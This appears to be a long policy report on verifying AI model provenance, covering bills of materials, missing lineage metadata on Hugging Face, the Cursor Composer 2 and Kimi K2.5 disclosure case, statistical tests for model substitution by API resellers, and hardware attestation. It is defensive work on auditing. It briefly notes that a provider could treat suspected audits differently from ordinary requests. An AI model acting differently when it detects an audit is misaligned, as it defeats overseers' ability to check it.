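Anyone can write a bill of materials, and the formats don't require the author to sign it. C2PA's guidance points out that an attacker could edit an unsigned SPDX file, including the hashes in it, and proposes attaching a Content Credential to the file. Erfan and colleagues describe AIBoMGen, a research tool that generates a signed bill of materials during training, with hashes and in-toto attestations. Recording these details during training seems better than asking a vendor to reconstruct them after a complaint.

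Governments have begun to list what these documents should contain. In July 2025, India's CERT-In issued guidelines that explicitly covered AI bills of materials. A month later, the US cybersecurity agency CISA published a draft list of minimum elements for software bills of materials, which added a hash for each component. A required hash would help the inspector identify C, but she would also need a required entry for A, because a fine-tuned model's ancestor may not count as one of its components.

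### How much do publishers declare?

On Hugging Face, publishers can fill in machine-readable fields for a model's base model, licence and training datasets. Three groups of researchers have counted how often they do so:

| Study | Models counted | Base model | Licence | Training dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jewitt and colleagues | 1.92 million, in August 2025 | 29.6% | Not compared | 7.1% |
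| Lu and colleagues | 191,375 compact or derived models, in May 2026 | 53.5% | 46.8% | Not compared |
| Erfan and colleagues | 97,940 models with over 100 downloads, in 2026 | Not compared | 73% | 39% |

*Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026), the source of the low figure for base models, started with every model the site listed. Some publishers trained their models from scratch, so the figure doesn't mean that 70% concealed a base model. *Visible but Not Yet Curatable* (Lu, Qian and Jin, 2026) used search terms to select compact models, adapters, quantised copies and similar files. Most such models have an ancestor, although a compact model might not, so 53.5% is more worrying than it first appears. The third study probably found better results for licences and datasets mainly because it focused on models that people download.

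Some models also declare datasets that researchers could not find on Hugging Face. Jewitt and colleagues narrowed their collection to models with at least one "like" and those models' ancestors, and found 12,514 different dataset names. They could match only 10,193 of them to datasets on Hugging Face. Even counting datasets declared by an ancestor, they could connect only about 26% of these models to any training data.

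Converting the pages into a standard format doesn't supply the missing facts. Erfan and colleagues ran an automatic generator on their 97,940 models and got a CycloneDX document for each. The fields the generator treats as required were complete in every document, but they contain only the name and version of the format, a serial number and the document's own version. Software can fill in all of these without any information about the model. Almost every document also had a description, but only 211 (0.2%) had one that was more than placeholder text.

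The average document scored 54 out of 100 for completeness, and the best scored 68.7. The score measures whether fields are filled in, not whether the entries are true. The reported fields also don't include one for the base model, so a good score isn't evidence that a document records the model's lineage well.

The generator may have caused some of the study's worst results. Seven fields, including those for intended use and training information, were empty in all 97,940 documents. Many publishers describe intended uses on their pages, so a count of zero suggests that the generator never extracts this information. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that its extraction rules may have affected which fields appeared.

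A person reading the page might find more than the tool did, but often not much more. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) examined 1.2 million *model cards*, the documents that describe models on Hugging Face, and found a median length of about 238 words. Some models have no card, and the cards follow no consistent structure.

Another problem is that a model named in a paper isn't always the one a new model was built from. Lu and colleagues also examined research papers about compact and derived models, and had an expert review 200 of them. The expert could identify the model family at least roughly in 79% of these papers, but only 28% had strict evidence for one main upstream family. A paper may mention Llama because it's the base model, because its answers served as training data, or because the researchers compared their own model with it. The review was meant to test the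 team's classification rules, so these percentages are only a rough guide to how common the problem is. Lu and colleagues conclude that knowing a model's family usually helps a librarian catalogue it but doesn't establish what its developer derived it from.

One proposal is a short record with seven fields. One field gives the type of relationship to the upstream model, such as "fine-tuned from", and another gives the strength of the evidence for it. The evidence field would be particularly useful to an overseer, who could then distinguish a documented ancestor from a guess. One of the proposal's examples, a small reasoning model called MobileLLM-R1-360M, already has public information for all seven fields, including the exact checkpoint it came from. Good documentation is therefore possible without new technology.

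Copyright notices could provide a second record of what a model was built from, because common open-source licences require people to preserve them when redistributing someone's work, but the notices are usually lost. Jewitt and colleagues looked at models and applications whose upstream material had both a licence text and a copyright notice. Only 27.6% of the models preserved the dataset's notice, and only 5.8% of the applications preserved the model's. An inspector tracing notices back from an application would therefore rarely reach the model, let alone its training data.

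### Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5

Companies, like hobbyists, sometimes release models with incomplete lineage. In March 2026, the coding platform Cursor released Composer 2, which it presented as its own model. VentureBeat reported that the launch announcement omitted the base model, Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Within hours, an outside developer found that Cursor's product had exposed an identifier for Kimi.

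Accounts differ on who made the discovery. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) credits Kimi employees. Constantin (2026), in *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds*, reports that two congressional committees later credited an outside developer, as VentureBeat did. The Kimi employees and the developer may both have played a part.

Cursor then confirmed the connection. Aman Sanger, one of its co-founders, called it "a miss to not mention the Kimi base" in the original announcement and promised to do better with the next model. The complaint was about disclosure, since Cursor's use of Kimi was apparently authorised. The Decoder reported that Cursor held a commercial licence through the hosting company Fireworks, and OnMSFT quoted Moonshot's Kimi account describing "an authorized commercial partnership".

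Lee Robinson, another Cursor employee, emphasised how much work the company had added. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports him saying that only about a quarter of the computing behind the final model came from the base. The Decoder instead reports a quarter of the pretraining, which is a different quantity. Either figure is relevant to who deserves credit for Composer 2's performance, but a customer can't use either to determine which of the model's behaviours or faults came from Kimi.

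Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) later supplied much of the missing lineage. Cursor chose Kimi K2.5, which has 1.04 trillion parameters, after comparing possible base models on its own tests. It continued pretraining the model on mostly code, first with shorter passages and then with much longer ones, and ended this stage with a short round of training on selected coding tasks. It also added new layers to make the model run faster. Finally, it used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempted coding tasks and Cursor's software adjusted the weights based on how well the model did.

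Under C2PA's guidance, Cursor could have recorded its model's development as a series of checkpoints, beginning with Kimi. A signature on Kimi's original files would not have revealed the connection, because Cursor updated all of the model's parameters during reinforcement learning. All four formats treat the base model as optional, so Cursor could have published a signed C2PA credential, a SLSA record and a bill of materials in either format without naming Kimi in any of them.

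Customers learned about Kimi from an identifier that Cursor could easily have hidden. Without it, they might have had to rely on tests that compare models' behaviour or weights.

Members of Congress wanted to know about the lineage for a different reason. In April, two House committees opened an inquiry into the security risks of Chinese models, naming Airbnb and Anysphere, the developer of Cursor (House Select Committee on China, *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere*, 2026). They later added the delivery company DoorDash. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that all three companies briefed lawmakers on how they had integrated Chinese models into their products. The committees therefore got their information by asking the companies, with the authority of Congress behind the request, rather than by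 reading provenance records.

Their report, published in November, also gives an idea of how disruptive it can be to learn a model's origins late. According to Constantin, DoorDash told the committees that it was making real use of 25 families of Chinese models. It could replace most of them almost at once, but one built into a larger system could take up to six months to replace. Anysphere said it planned to explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models but gave no timetable.

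Composer 2's successor, Composer 2.5, also started from Kimi K2.5. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Cursor has not disclosed the data it used for the additional pretraining and fine-tuning. Outsiders now know the name of the starting model (the clinic's A) but not what is in the added training data (the clinic's D).

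## Can outsiders check a model's identity without trusting its records?

An exposed identifier revealed Composer 2's base model, but overseers can't rely on such luck. Researchers have developed two kinds of test that don't depend on a company's records. One checks whether an online service runs the model it claims to run, and the other checks whether one model is derived from another. Both produce statistical evidence, which is weaker than a matching hash.

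### Comparing samples of answers

Asking a chatbot which model it is doesn't help much. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that models could name their family and developer but gave reliable answers about their size or compression less than 5% of the time.

A better method uses the fact that a language model chooses its words partly by chance. It gives different answers to the same prompt, some more often than others, and the pattern differs between models. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this into a statistical test. The auditor sends the same prompts to the service and to a reference copy, which is a copy of the claimed model that the auditor trusts. Software then compares pairs of answers to the same prompt:

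```
difference =  average similarity of two reference answers
            + average similarity of two service answers
            - 2 x average similarity of one answer from each
```

Similarity here is the number of positions where two answers have the same token (a word or part of a word). If both sets of answers come from the same model, the difference between them should be close to zero. To decide how large a difference is suspicious, the software can shuffle the two sets together many times and recalculate the difference each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a difference as large as the real one, the auditor rejects the service's claim. A service that matches the reference exactly will still fail about one test in 20.

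In simulations with about ten answers per prompt, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for changes such as compression and watermarking. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, and 11 gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. These differences are unlikely to be due to chance, because the researchers used a stricter 1% threshold and accepted two levels of numerical precision. One service differed from its reference about as much as a different model would. However, the test can't distinguish a cheaper model from a badly configured one. The researchers disclosed that Liang co-founded Together AI, which was one of the nine companies tested and among those whose services all passed.

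Cai and colleagues found that tests like this can easily miss smaller changes. They trained classifiers to distinguish the answers of four models from those of their compressed copies, and the classifiers were right 49% to 52% of the time, no better than chance. In earlier work by other researchers, the same kind of classifier told different models apart with about 98% accuracy. The statistical test did better on large compressed models, but not when only 20% of the answers came from the compressed copy.

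Some services also return log probabilities, which show the probability the model assigned to each token. These gave a stronger signal, but they varied somewhat with hardware and software, and many services don't provide them in full.

### Resellers that misstate their model

Several studies from 2026 looked at companies that resell access to other developers' models. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", unofficial services that offer models such as GPT-5 in places where the developer doesn't sell them. They found 17 such services in the code or methods of 187 academic papers, and tested 24 model offerings from three of the services.

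The main method was fingerprinting, in which software compares a service's answers to a few chosen questions with known models' answers and picks the closest match. Eleven of the 24 offerings (46%) matched a different model from the one advertised, and another three matched the right model only loosely. Two of the three services sold a model as "GPT-5" that most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model.

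The researchers also built six services of their own, three honest and three not, to measure the error rates:

| Method | Honest service wrongly rejected | Substitute missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fingerprinting | 3% | 5% |
| Gao and colleagues' test | 4.7% | 18.7% |

Errors at those rates can't explain 11 failures out of 24, though some individual results are less certain. In two cases the closest match was a larger version of the advertised model, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini, and a reseller trying to save money would have little reason to make that switch. The three unofficial resellers also aren't representative of established hosting companies.

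A correct match can also be misleading. All three services offered a Gemini 2.5 Flash that passed the fingerprint check, but it scored about 37% on medical exam questions, compared with 84% through Google's own API. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers ran the real model with its reasoning turned off or sharply reduced. The reasoning setting would probably matter more than the model's name to an inspector investigating a wrong dose.

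*Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (Lin, Wan and colleagues, 2026) found similar variation among ten commercial gateways, which sell access to many developers' models through one account. The study's software classified 97% of answers from OpenAI's own API as GPT-5. For the nine gateways that offered GPT-5, the figure ranged from 13% to 97%.

### Honest services that fail

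Two honest companies can run the same model differently. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026) compared 15 pairs of providers that offered the same model, and their test flagged 14. They attributed the results to real differences in compression and low-level software. The clinic might want to know about those differences, but they don't show that anyone lied about the model.

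In *CertClaim*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran one open-weight model, Qwen3.5-27B, in nine ordinary configurations, such as with reasoning on or off, or with different standing instructions. They then applied six published identity tests. Each test wrongly rejected the honest service in at least one configuration, and three, including Gao and colleagues' test, rejected it whenever the model's reasoning was off. Some permitted settings changed the model's behaviour more than replacing it with a fine-tuned or compressed copy did.

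Collecting more answers makes this problem worse, because a larger sample makes any real difference easier to detect, even a permitted one. Cheap tests have the same weakness. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that asks models to make simple choices, such as picking a number or a colour. Five prompts, repeated 50 times each, clearly separated honest services from substitutes across 240 pairings of 16 models. An audit cost less than five cents for each of the four models in the cost analysis. But adding a harmless instruction or lowering the limit on answer length could make an honest service fail.

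The newest methods compare a service with a list of permitted configurations. The auditor rejects the provider's claim only if none of them could plausibly have produced the service's answers. In all 18 settings that Lu and colleagues tested, their version's rate of false accusations was consistent with a 5% limit. A service running a substitute got a more suspicious score than one running the claimed model about 99% of the time. This fell to 88% when the substitute was made by blending the claimed model's weights with those of a closely related model.

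*API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, presents a test for detecting services that send only some requests to a cheaper model. On 26 apparently honest services, the test's false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. When a tenth of the answers came from a substitute, the test detected it with 200 requests at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. In one setting, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, the test never detected it, even with 400 requests. After the researchers adjusted two older tests to allow the same configurations, those tests detected none of the 10% substitutions they were tried on.

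Identifying the model behind an AI agent requires a different kind of evidence, because an agent may return only a command, such as one to cancel a prescription. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) identifies a model by which software tools it chooses. The paper reports detecting every substitution in 630 pairs of models, with a 7% false-positive rate when the provider had added its own instructions. Lu and colleagues rebuilt the method from the paper's description and got false alarms on 20% of services that were running the advertised model, even in the default configuration. An inspector should probably measure the error rate on the kind of service she is investigating instead of relying on a published figure.

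### Testing for a shared ancestor

Lineage tests could help the inspector if the vendor's records omit the base model or name the wrong one. The most direct tests compare weights, because a fine-tuned model usually keeps recognisable traces of its parent's weights, whereas a model trained from scratch starts from random ones.

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) used 21 models with the Llama-7B architecture, chosen because public documentation showed which of them were related. One of its tests runs random sequences of tokens through two models and compares the activity of their internal units in each of 32 layers. It combines the results into a p-value, which is the probability of finding so much similarity if the models were independent. A more general version also effectively separated related models from independent ones. Both tests require the weights of both models, so the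 inspector could compare the file from the host's disk with the published base model, but outsiders couldn't have tested Composer 2 this way.

*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test based on models' outputs. Its premise is that a model made by ordinary customisation resembles its parent more than it resembles unrelated models. The test was highly accurate on collections of real models. However, the premise may not hold after extensive retraining, and Cursor put a great deal of further training into Composer 2.

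Accuracy in this kind of test includes both precision, the share of models identified as relatives that are relatives, and recall, the share of relatives that the test finds. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) prioritizes recall. Its method repeatedly finds a candidate that is unusually similar to the model under test and moves it to a list, until no remaining candidate stands out. The probability that the list includes every true relative is at least a chosen level, such as 95%. The list is good for deciding which developers to contact, but a given model on it doesn't necessarily have a 95% chance of being a relative.

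A related model also isn't necessarily the one the vendor started from. If the vendor had started from the hobbyist's fine-tuned copy but declared the original open model, both would probably appear on the list, since the assistant descends from both. The inspector could confirm the model family but might still not know whether the training data included the hobbyist's health forum posts.

### Missing references and moving targets

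Every test of a running service needs a reference to compare it with. *API-TAIL* and the test in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) both require the claimed model's weights, so they work only for open-weight models unless a developer shares its weights privately. For a closed model such as GPT-5, an auditor can use answers from OpenAI's own API as the reference. This can expose a dishonest reseller, but it can't show whether OpenAI itself is running the version described in its safety report.

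The clinic's assistant is even harder to check because the vendor fine-tuned it privately. If the inspector compared it with the public base model, the test would only confirm that the two differ, which everyone already knew.

Services also change between tests. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) detected one change in GPT-4o on Microsoft's Azure between June and December 2025, and three in a DeepSeek model on Fireworks. A change doesn't always mean a new model. On another service, the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change to the tokenizer.

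If the patient got the wrong dose on 3 November and the inspector tests the service on 1 December, the test only shows how the service behaves in December. Regular monitoring would help, but it can be expensive. According to *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026), one project that ran ordinary benchmarks on five services stopped after 40 days because of the cost. It would be cheaper for safety testers to save a few hundred of a model's answers when they evaluate it. Gao and colleagues' test can use those answers as its reference to check later whether the service still behaves like the version the testers saw.

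A provider that wanted to pass could also treat suspected audits differently from ordinary requests.

### From a failed test to an accusation

Even a test with a low error rate can produce many false accusations. Suppose a regulator tests 100 hosting companies, ten of which are secretly using a cheaper model. If the test catches 80% of the dishonest companies and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones, it will flag eight dishonest companies and four or five honest ones, so about a third of the flagged companies would be innocent. Repeating the test would remove many errors due to chance, but a company using a permitted setting, such as turning off the model's reasoning, could still fail every time.

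Zhang and colleagues advise researchers to avoid a service that fails any one of their recommended checks. That standard is sensible for choosing a supplier, where a mistake does little harm, but an accusation should require stronger evidence. They use the term "deceptive model claim" only when a service's answers match a specific other model, and they say that even a match doesn't establish what the operator intended.

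One failed test would justify the inspector's asking the vendor and the host for their records. Before accusing anyone publicly, she should have failures on several days, from more than one kind of test, against every configuration the vendor was entitled to use. A match to a particular cheaper model would strengthen the case. She should also have direct evidence, such as the host's logs or the files on its servers, before imposing a penalty, because a difference in behaviour has too many innocent explanations.

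The vendor's signed record makes this easier. If the inspector has the signed October files and a declared list of settings, she can run the assistant on her own computer and use it as the reference copy that the public lacks. The list shows which differences are allowed. If the live service then gives clearly different answers, the vendor can't easily reply that she tested the wrong version or overlooked a permitted setting.

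If the service passes, she has evidence from outside the company that it behaved like the October release, at least on the prompts she tried that day. But she would need evidence from the machine itself to show that the host had loaded the October files.

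## Can hardware prove which model is running?

The inspector can match the files on the host's disk to the vendor's signed October release, but patients talk to the copy in the server's memory. Some processors can provide evidence about that copy. They can set aside a trusted execution environment, a protected area that neither the rest of the machine nor its administrator can read or change. On recent server chips, this area can hold a whole virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system), so the host could run its usual model-serving software inside it.

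### From start-up to a signed report

Remote attestation lets a distant checker find out what the protected machine has loaded. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), the design document for a service that summarises private messages with AI, describes the procedure on AMD processors and NVIDIA graphics processors (GPUs), which do most of a model's calculations. If the clinic's host used a similar design, a check would work like this:

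1. The protected machine starts, and a security processor inside the AMD chip hashes its start-up software.
2. Each layer of software checks the hash of the next before running it, up to the program that serves the model.
3. The machine hashes the weights and other files as it loads them. It also asks the GPU for a signed report on its firmware and settings, and shuts down if the report doesn't match the values NVIDIA publishes.
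4. The inspector's software connects and sends a random number, so that the server can't reuse an old report.
5. The security processor signs a report covering the start-up hash, the random number and the hashes of the loaded files. The signing key comes from a secret fixed in the chip at manufacture.
6. The inspector's software traces the key's certificate back to AMD, checks the random number, and compares each hash with the value it expects.

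The evidence for the clinic's assistant might contain this, with invented values:

```
MEASURED BY THE PROCESSOR
  start-up software:       hash 6d02...

MEASURED BY THAT SOFTWARE
  weights:                 hash C
  tokenizer and settings:  hash 19fe...
  vendor's instructions:   hash a480...
  GPU:                     genuine, protected mode on

FRESHNESS
  random number:           the one the inspector sent

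SIGNATURE by a key tied to this chip
```

If hash C is on the list the vendor signed in October, the inspector knows this server has loaded the October release. If the software hashes everything it loads, she can also learn about things the signature on the weights didn't cover, such as the vendor's standing instructions or an extra file of adapter weights. The signed evidence also covers a newly created public key. Her software encrypts its questions so that only the holder of the matching private key can read them. This prevents the host from showing her one machine's report while another machine answers.

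The weights' hash is only as reliable as the software that computed it. That software could hash the October file but generate answers from a different one, and the chip's signature would still verify. Someone therefore has to read the source code and confirm that it compiles to a program matching the start-up hash in the report. This requires a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the same source gets an identical program. The essay *private ai clouds are the future of inference* reported that neither Apple nor Meta had fully reproducible builds for their private AI services.

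### Evidence for a single answer

Ordinary attestation shows what a server contains, but not that the server produced a particular output, such as a wrong dose. *Verifiable and Confidential DNN Inference on Low-End Edge Devices* (2026) distinguishes it from "proof of execution", which shows that a particular function ran to completion on a given input and produced a given output.

*Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) proposed "inference cards", which contain hashes of the prompt, the model and the answer, signed from inside the processor's protected environment. Laminator can also produce attested versions of the claims that publishers make in model cards. For example, a small program inside the environment tests a model's accuracy, and the processor signs a card containing the score and hashes of the model and the test data. If this card and an inference card contain the same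 model hash, a reader can conclude that the answer came from the model with that score. The signature doesn't show whether the test data was any good, so Laminator relies on certificates from trusted outside bodies for that.

The prototype used Intel chips and six small models, the largest with under 15 million parameters. *PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to large language models on Intel processors and NVIDIA H100 GPUs, and defined attestations for fine-tuning, quantisation and whole chat sessions. Training data is hard to attest in practice because training programs usually read a large dataset from ordinary storage in random order. PAL*M therefore hashes each record as the program reads it and combines the hashes in a way that doesn't depend on the order.

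*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to link a model's answers to its safety tests. The developer loads a model into a protected machine and an auditor loads test questions, so neither has to show its material to the other. The machine runs the test and publishes a signed result in a transparency log. When the model is later deployed, another protected machine looks up that result and runs the model only if its hash matches the audited model's. With each answer, users can get a signed statement that links the model, the audit result, the prompt and the answer.

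The same system can compress a model inside the protected machine and sign the hashes of both versions. For the clinic's four-bit copy, the signed record would show that C came from B, so an inspector wouldn't have to repeat the vendor's compression bit for bit, which Liu and Tsai found difficult.

Schnabl and colleagues' prototype was too slow for a busy service because it ran without a GPU. A compressed 8-billion-parameter Llama model produced fewer than two tokens a second, compared with 202 for an uncompressed copy on a GPU. Running the model cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens in the protected environment, $2.61 on a similar unprotected processor and $0.12 on the GPU. The protected version therefore cost about 48 times as much as the GPU version. The paper's summary gives this ratio as 21.7, which matches the unprotected processor instead. The researchers expect that using protected GPUs could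 reduce the overhead to about five times.

### Atlas and the model's history

An attested server could identify C as the running model without showing what the vendor built it from. Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025) use attestation to document how a model was built in *Atlas*, a framework from Intel's research labs. The design doesn't require trust in the companies that train models, the cloud services that run the training, or the sites that distribute the results, but it does require trust in the hardware, the operator of the transparency log and whoever checks the records.

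Atlas attaches a recording program to the system that processes data or trains a model. Training runs in a protected virtual machine. The program hashes every input and output file. At the end of each step, it writes a manifest in C2PA's format, adds the attestation from the Intel processor, and signs the manifest with a key generated in the protected environment. The manifest goes into an extended version of Rekor, the log software that Sigstore uses. Each new record contains the hashes of the records for its inputs.

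For the clinic's assistant, these hashes would link the released version C to the fine-tuned weights B, and B to the base model A and the medical conversations D. A verification tool checks who signed each record, then whether the software ran as expected, and finally follows the chain back as far as its user wants. If the vendor had started from the hobbyist's copy, Atlas would have recorded that copy's hash. Atlas doesn't record steps that happened before anyone installed it, so A's training would remain undocumented unless A's developer had also used a similar system.

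The two case studies were modest. One fine-tuned BERT, an older and fairly small language model. The other fine-tuned two versions of a BGE reranker, which sorts search results by relevance, each based on a model with about two billion parameters. Recording and attestation added less than 8% to training time, mostly for writing manifests. Checking time grew in proportion to model size, and storing earlier results cut it by up to half.

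Spoczynski and colleagues call these performance tests preliminary. They also name GPU attestation as a gap, which is serious because companies train large models on GPUs. In the prototype, the checking service was part of the recording program, but an inspector would want to run the checks on her own computer.

### What protection costs

*Atlas* and *PAL*M* report an overhead of around 10% or less for attesting models, but running a large model in protected mode adds its own overhead. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran the same jobs on the same machine with protection on and off. A model with 229 billion parameters lost about 1.5% of its speed on four GPUs and about 3% on eight. These results on NVIDIA's newer GPUs suggest that *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) is too pessimistic in calling it impractical to run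 whole fine-tuning or inference systems this way because of limited memory and slow performance.

| Source | What the figure covers | Added cost |
|---|---|---|
| Duddu and colleagues | Attesting the training of small models | 0.32% or less |
| Duddu and colleagues | Attesting one answer with a new hardware report | 40% to 3,955% |
| Duddu and colleagues | Attesting one answer with a reusable signing key | 17% to 117% |
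| Chantasantitam and colleagues | Attesting common operations on language models | Under 11% |
| Spoczynski and colleagues | Recording and attesting fine-tuning | Under 8% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Running a model in protected mode, well configured | 1% to 3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Training in protected mode on eight GPUs | 10% to 13% |

The 3,955% figure comes from a tiny model that answered in under a millisecond, while the hardware report took about 29 milliseconds. A patient waiting several seconds for a chatbot wouldn't notice that delay. Laminator also rehashed the model for every answer. That would be far too slow for a large model, but a server could hash the weights once when it loads them.

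These overheads partly add up, because Laminator and PAL*M measured the extra work of attestation on machines already in protected mode, while Asad and Grunseid measured protected mode itself, without attestation. Asad and Grunseid also found losses of 30% to 40% with standard serving software, mainly because of settings that an operator could change. Both work for Confidential.ai, a vendor in this field, so independent tests would be welcome. Still, overhead no longer seems a good reason for a large host to refuse attestation.

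### Services that already attest

Technology companies have adopted attestation mainly to persuade users that nobody, including the companies' own staff, can read personal data while a model processes it. Their services therefore provide much better evidence about the code that handles the data than about the model that generates the answer.

Apple launched its service in 2024. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, an iPhone sends a request only to servers that can attest to running software listed in a public log. Apple promised to publish every production version of that software for inspection, normally within 90 days. In the announcement, Apple says the models have the same protection against tampering but mentions no plan to publish their weights.

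Meta also records hashes of the model weights and the system prompts (the standing instructions) in a log run by Cloudflare. Researchers can examine the programs, but the weights and prompts remain private. An outsider could therefore notice that Meta had logged a new model but learn nothing else about it.

Google's Private AI Compute gave outsiders less to check. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025) is a review of the system by NCC Group, a security company Google hired. Google published hashes of its server programs, but its internal systems checked the attestations, and the user's phone relied on the result. Google said it planned to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence in later releases.

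| Service | Who checks the attestation | What outsiders learn about the model |
|---|---|---|
| Apple Private Cloud Compute | The user's device | Its files have protection against tampering |
| Meta Private Processing | The user's app, and Meta's protected servers among themselves | Hashes of its weights and instructions |
| Google Private AI Compute, November 2025 | Google's internal systems | The published hashes cover programs |
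| A rented machine with NVIDIA protection | The customer | Whatever the customer's software measures and discloses |

On a rented machine, the model's owner usually benefits most. NVIDIA's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle* explains that the weights stay encrypted outside the protected machine, and that any change to the measured software affects whether the machine gets the keys. The clinic's vendor could use this to ensure that the host runs only approved software. But according to NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, the model's owner decides which measurements to approve. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* notes that a company that fine-tunes someone else's model may count as its owner. If so, the vendor would write the list of acceptable hashes itself, and the inspector would need a list from another source, such as the signed October release or a safety tester's report.

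Most business customers can't get even this limited evidence from the large model providers. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examined what Anthropic, OpenAI, Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's Bedrock offered to developers. None let customers check through the API that a model was running in a protected environment, and none attached a certificate to each answer identifying the weights. The closest feature was a signature that Anthropic and Google put on a model's intermediate reasoning, which lets the provider recognise its own text when a developer sends it back. Ansari attributes the lack of protected inference to product decisions, because the technology already exists, and expects that providers could offer it within two or three years if a regulator required it. Certificates for individual answers need more research.

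Meta's design also partly addresses the problem that a model's signature remains valid after the vendor finds a fault in the model. Approval for a model expires after some months, and Meta can cancel it sooner through a list it publishes every three hours. The clinic's vendor could use such a list to stop every server from loading the version with the dosing error.

However, privacy rules make it harder to investigate afterwards. Meta's and Apple's servers don't keep conversations, so if the clinic's assistant worked the same way, the host would have no copy of the wrong answer. WhatsApp users can export a report containing their request, the response and the attestation evidence, but they have to turn the feature on first. An inspector would have a much stronger case if the patient could provide such a report.

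### The chip maker and the owner of the building

Every attestation depends on the company that made the chip. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), the evidence relies on the design of the protected environment, up-to-date reference values and the hardware vendor's attestation service. This dependence is most problematic when the chip maker also runs the AI service. *OpenPcc* (2026) calls Apple's guarantees questionable because the operator and the root of trust are essentially the same party. Anderson and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about Google, which designs its own AI chips. They found strong protection against a rogue employee but none against a decision by Google as a whole, and they saw no practical way to avoid this.

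Apple has since reduced the problem for part of its service. In June 2026, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that some requests would run on Google Cloud, on machines with Intel processors, NVIDIA GPUs and a Google security chip. Attestation there relies on at least two independent vendors for components that could leak user data, so one dishonest or compromised supplier shouldn't be enough to fake it. Apple also keeps a tamper-evident list of the hardware, but it still decides alone which software its devices will accept.

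Cryptography could in principle replace trust in the chip. A zero-knowledge proof shows, without revealing the weights, that a specific model produced an answer. But Ansari reports that producing such proofs for the largest models is orders of magnitude too slow and expensive for commercial use.

Research published in 2025 showed that someone with physical access to a server can defeat some of these hardware protections. The chip makers reply that their products aren't designed to stop such attacks. That limit is reasonable for a cloud customer who trusts the data centre's guards, but under an industry definition that Meta quotes, the protection should also keep out people with physical access. As further safeguards, Apple photographs its servers' components at high resolution before sealing the servers, and both Apple and Meta route requests through an outside company so that an attacker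 can't direct a chosen user's data to a compromised machine.

For accountability, though, the person with physical access may be the suspect. The clinic's host owns the servers and controls the building, and it might save money by running a smaller model. Attestation would make this cheating much harder, since the host would have to attack its own hardware instead of editing a settings file. In a serious case, an inspector might still want to look at the machines.

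Unmitigated Risk (2026), a security blog whose author supports the technology, argues that the technology's record of vulnerabilities grows every year and that the systems for checking attestations don't work at scale. The inspector would need to know whether the host's chip had the latest security fixes on the day of the wrong dose. AMD's reports help because they include firmware versions.

### Models spread over many processors

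A large model may need eight GPUs in one machine, or several machines, and a complete attestation has to cover all of them and the connections between them. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) examined NVIDIA's B300 systems, in which the host can divide a group of connected GPUs among customers. A customer can check the processor, the GPUs and whether the connections appear to work. But the attestation evidence doesn't yet cover the host software that manages those connections, or the routes it sets up.

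Meta acknowledges that data passes unencrypted between NVIDIA's older Hopper GPUs, but considers the risk limited because the links are very fast and nobody sells equipment for intercepting them. The newer Blackwell GPUs encrypt these links. When several machines work on one request, Meta's servers attest to one another before they exchange data, so the user's phone needs to check only the first. The inspector would therefore be relying on the first server's software to have checked the others properly.

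### Secret weights and absent servers

A hash identifies a model only to someone who already knows what the hash belongs to. If a closed provider's server attests to weights with the hash 4b7e..., a customer can't tell whether that is the model in the safety report, a compressed copy or last year's version. The customer can still notice if the hash changes over time. To learn more, they need a trustworthy statement about the model with that hash, such as a safety tester's signed result. *Attestable Audits* shows how to produce such a result without releasing the weights. Until developers put hashes in their safety reports, though, an attested hash would be of little use for finding the right report.

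Attestation also shows nothing about servers that don't take part. The host could run the October release on one attested machine for the inspector to test, and send most patients to a cheaper model elsewhere. Every report from the attested machine would still be accurate. Apple prevents this by programming its devices to refuse any server without an acceptable attestation. The clinic could ask for the same check in the patients' app, but the vendor writes the app, and could remove the check in an update or let requests through when the protected servers are busy. The clinic would be safer sending every request through its own computer, which could check each server's attestation before passing on a patient's question and keep the evidence with the answer. The clinic can insist on this only if the contract requires the host to provide attestations.

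## How would model records connect to the governance of computing power?

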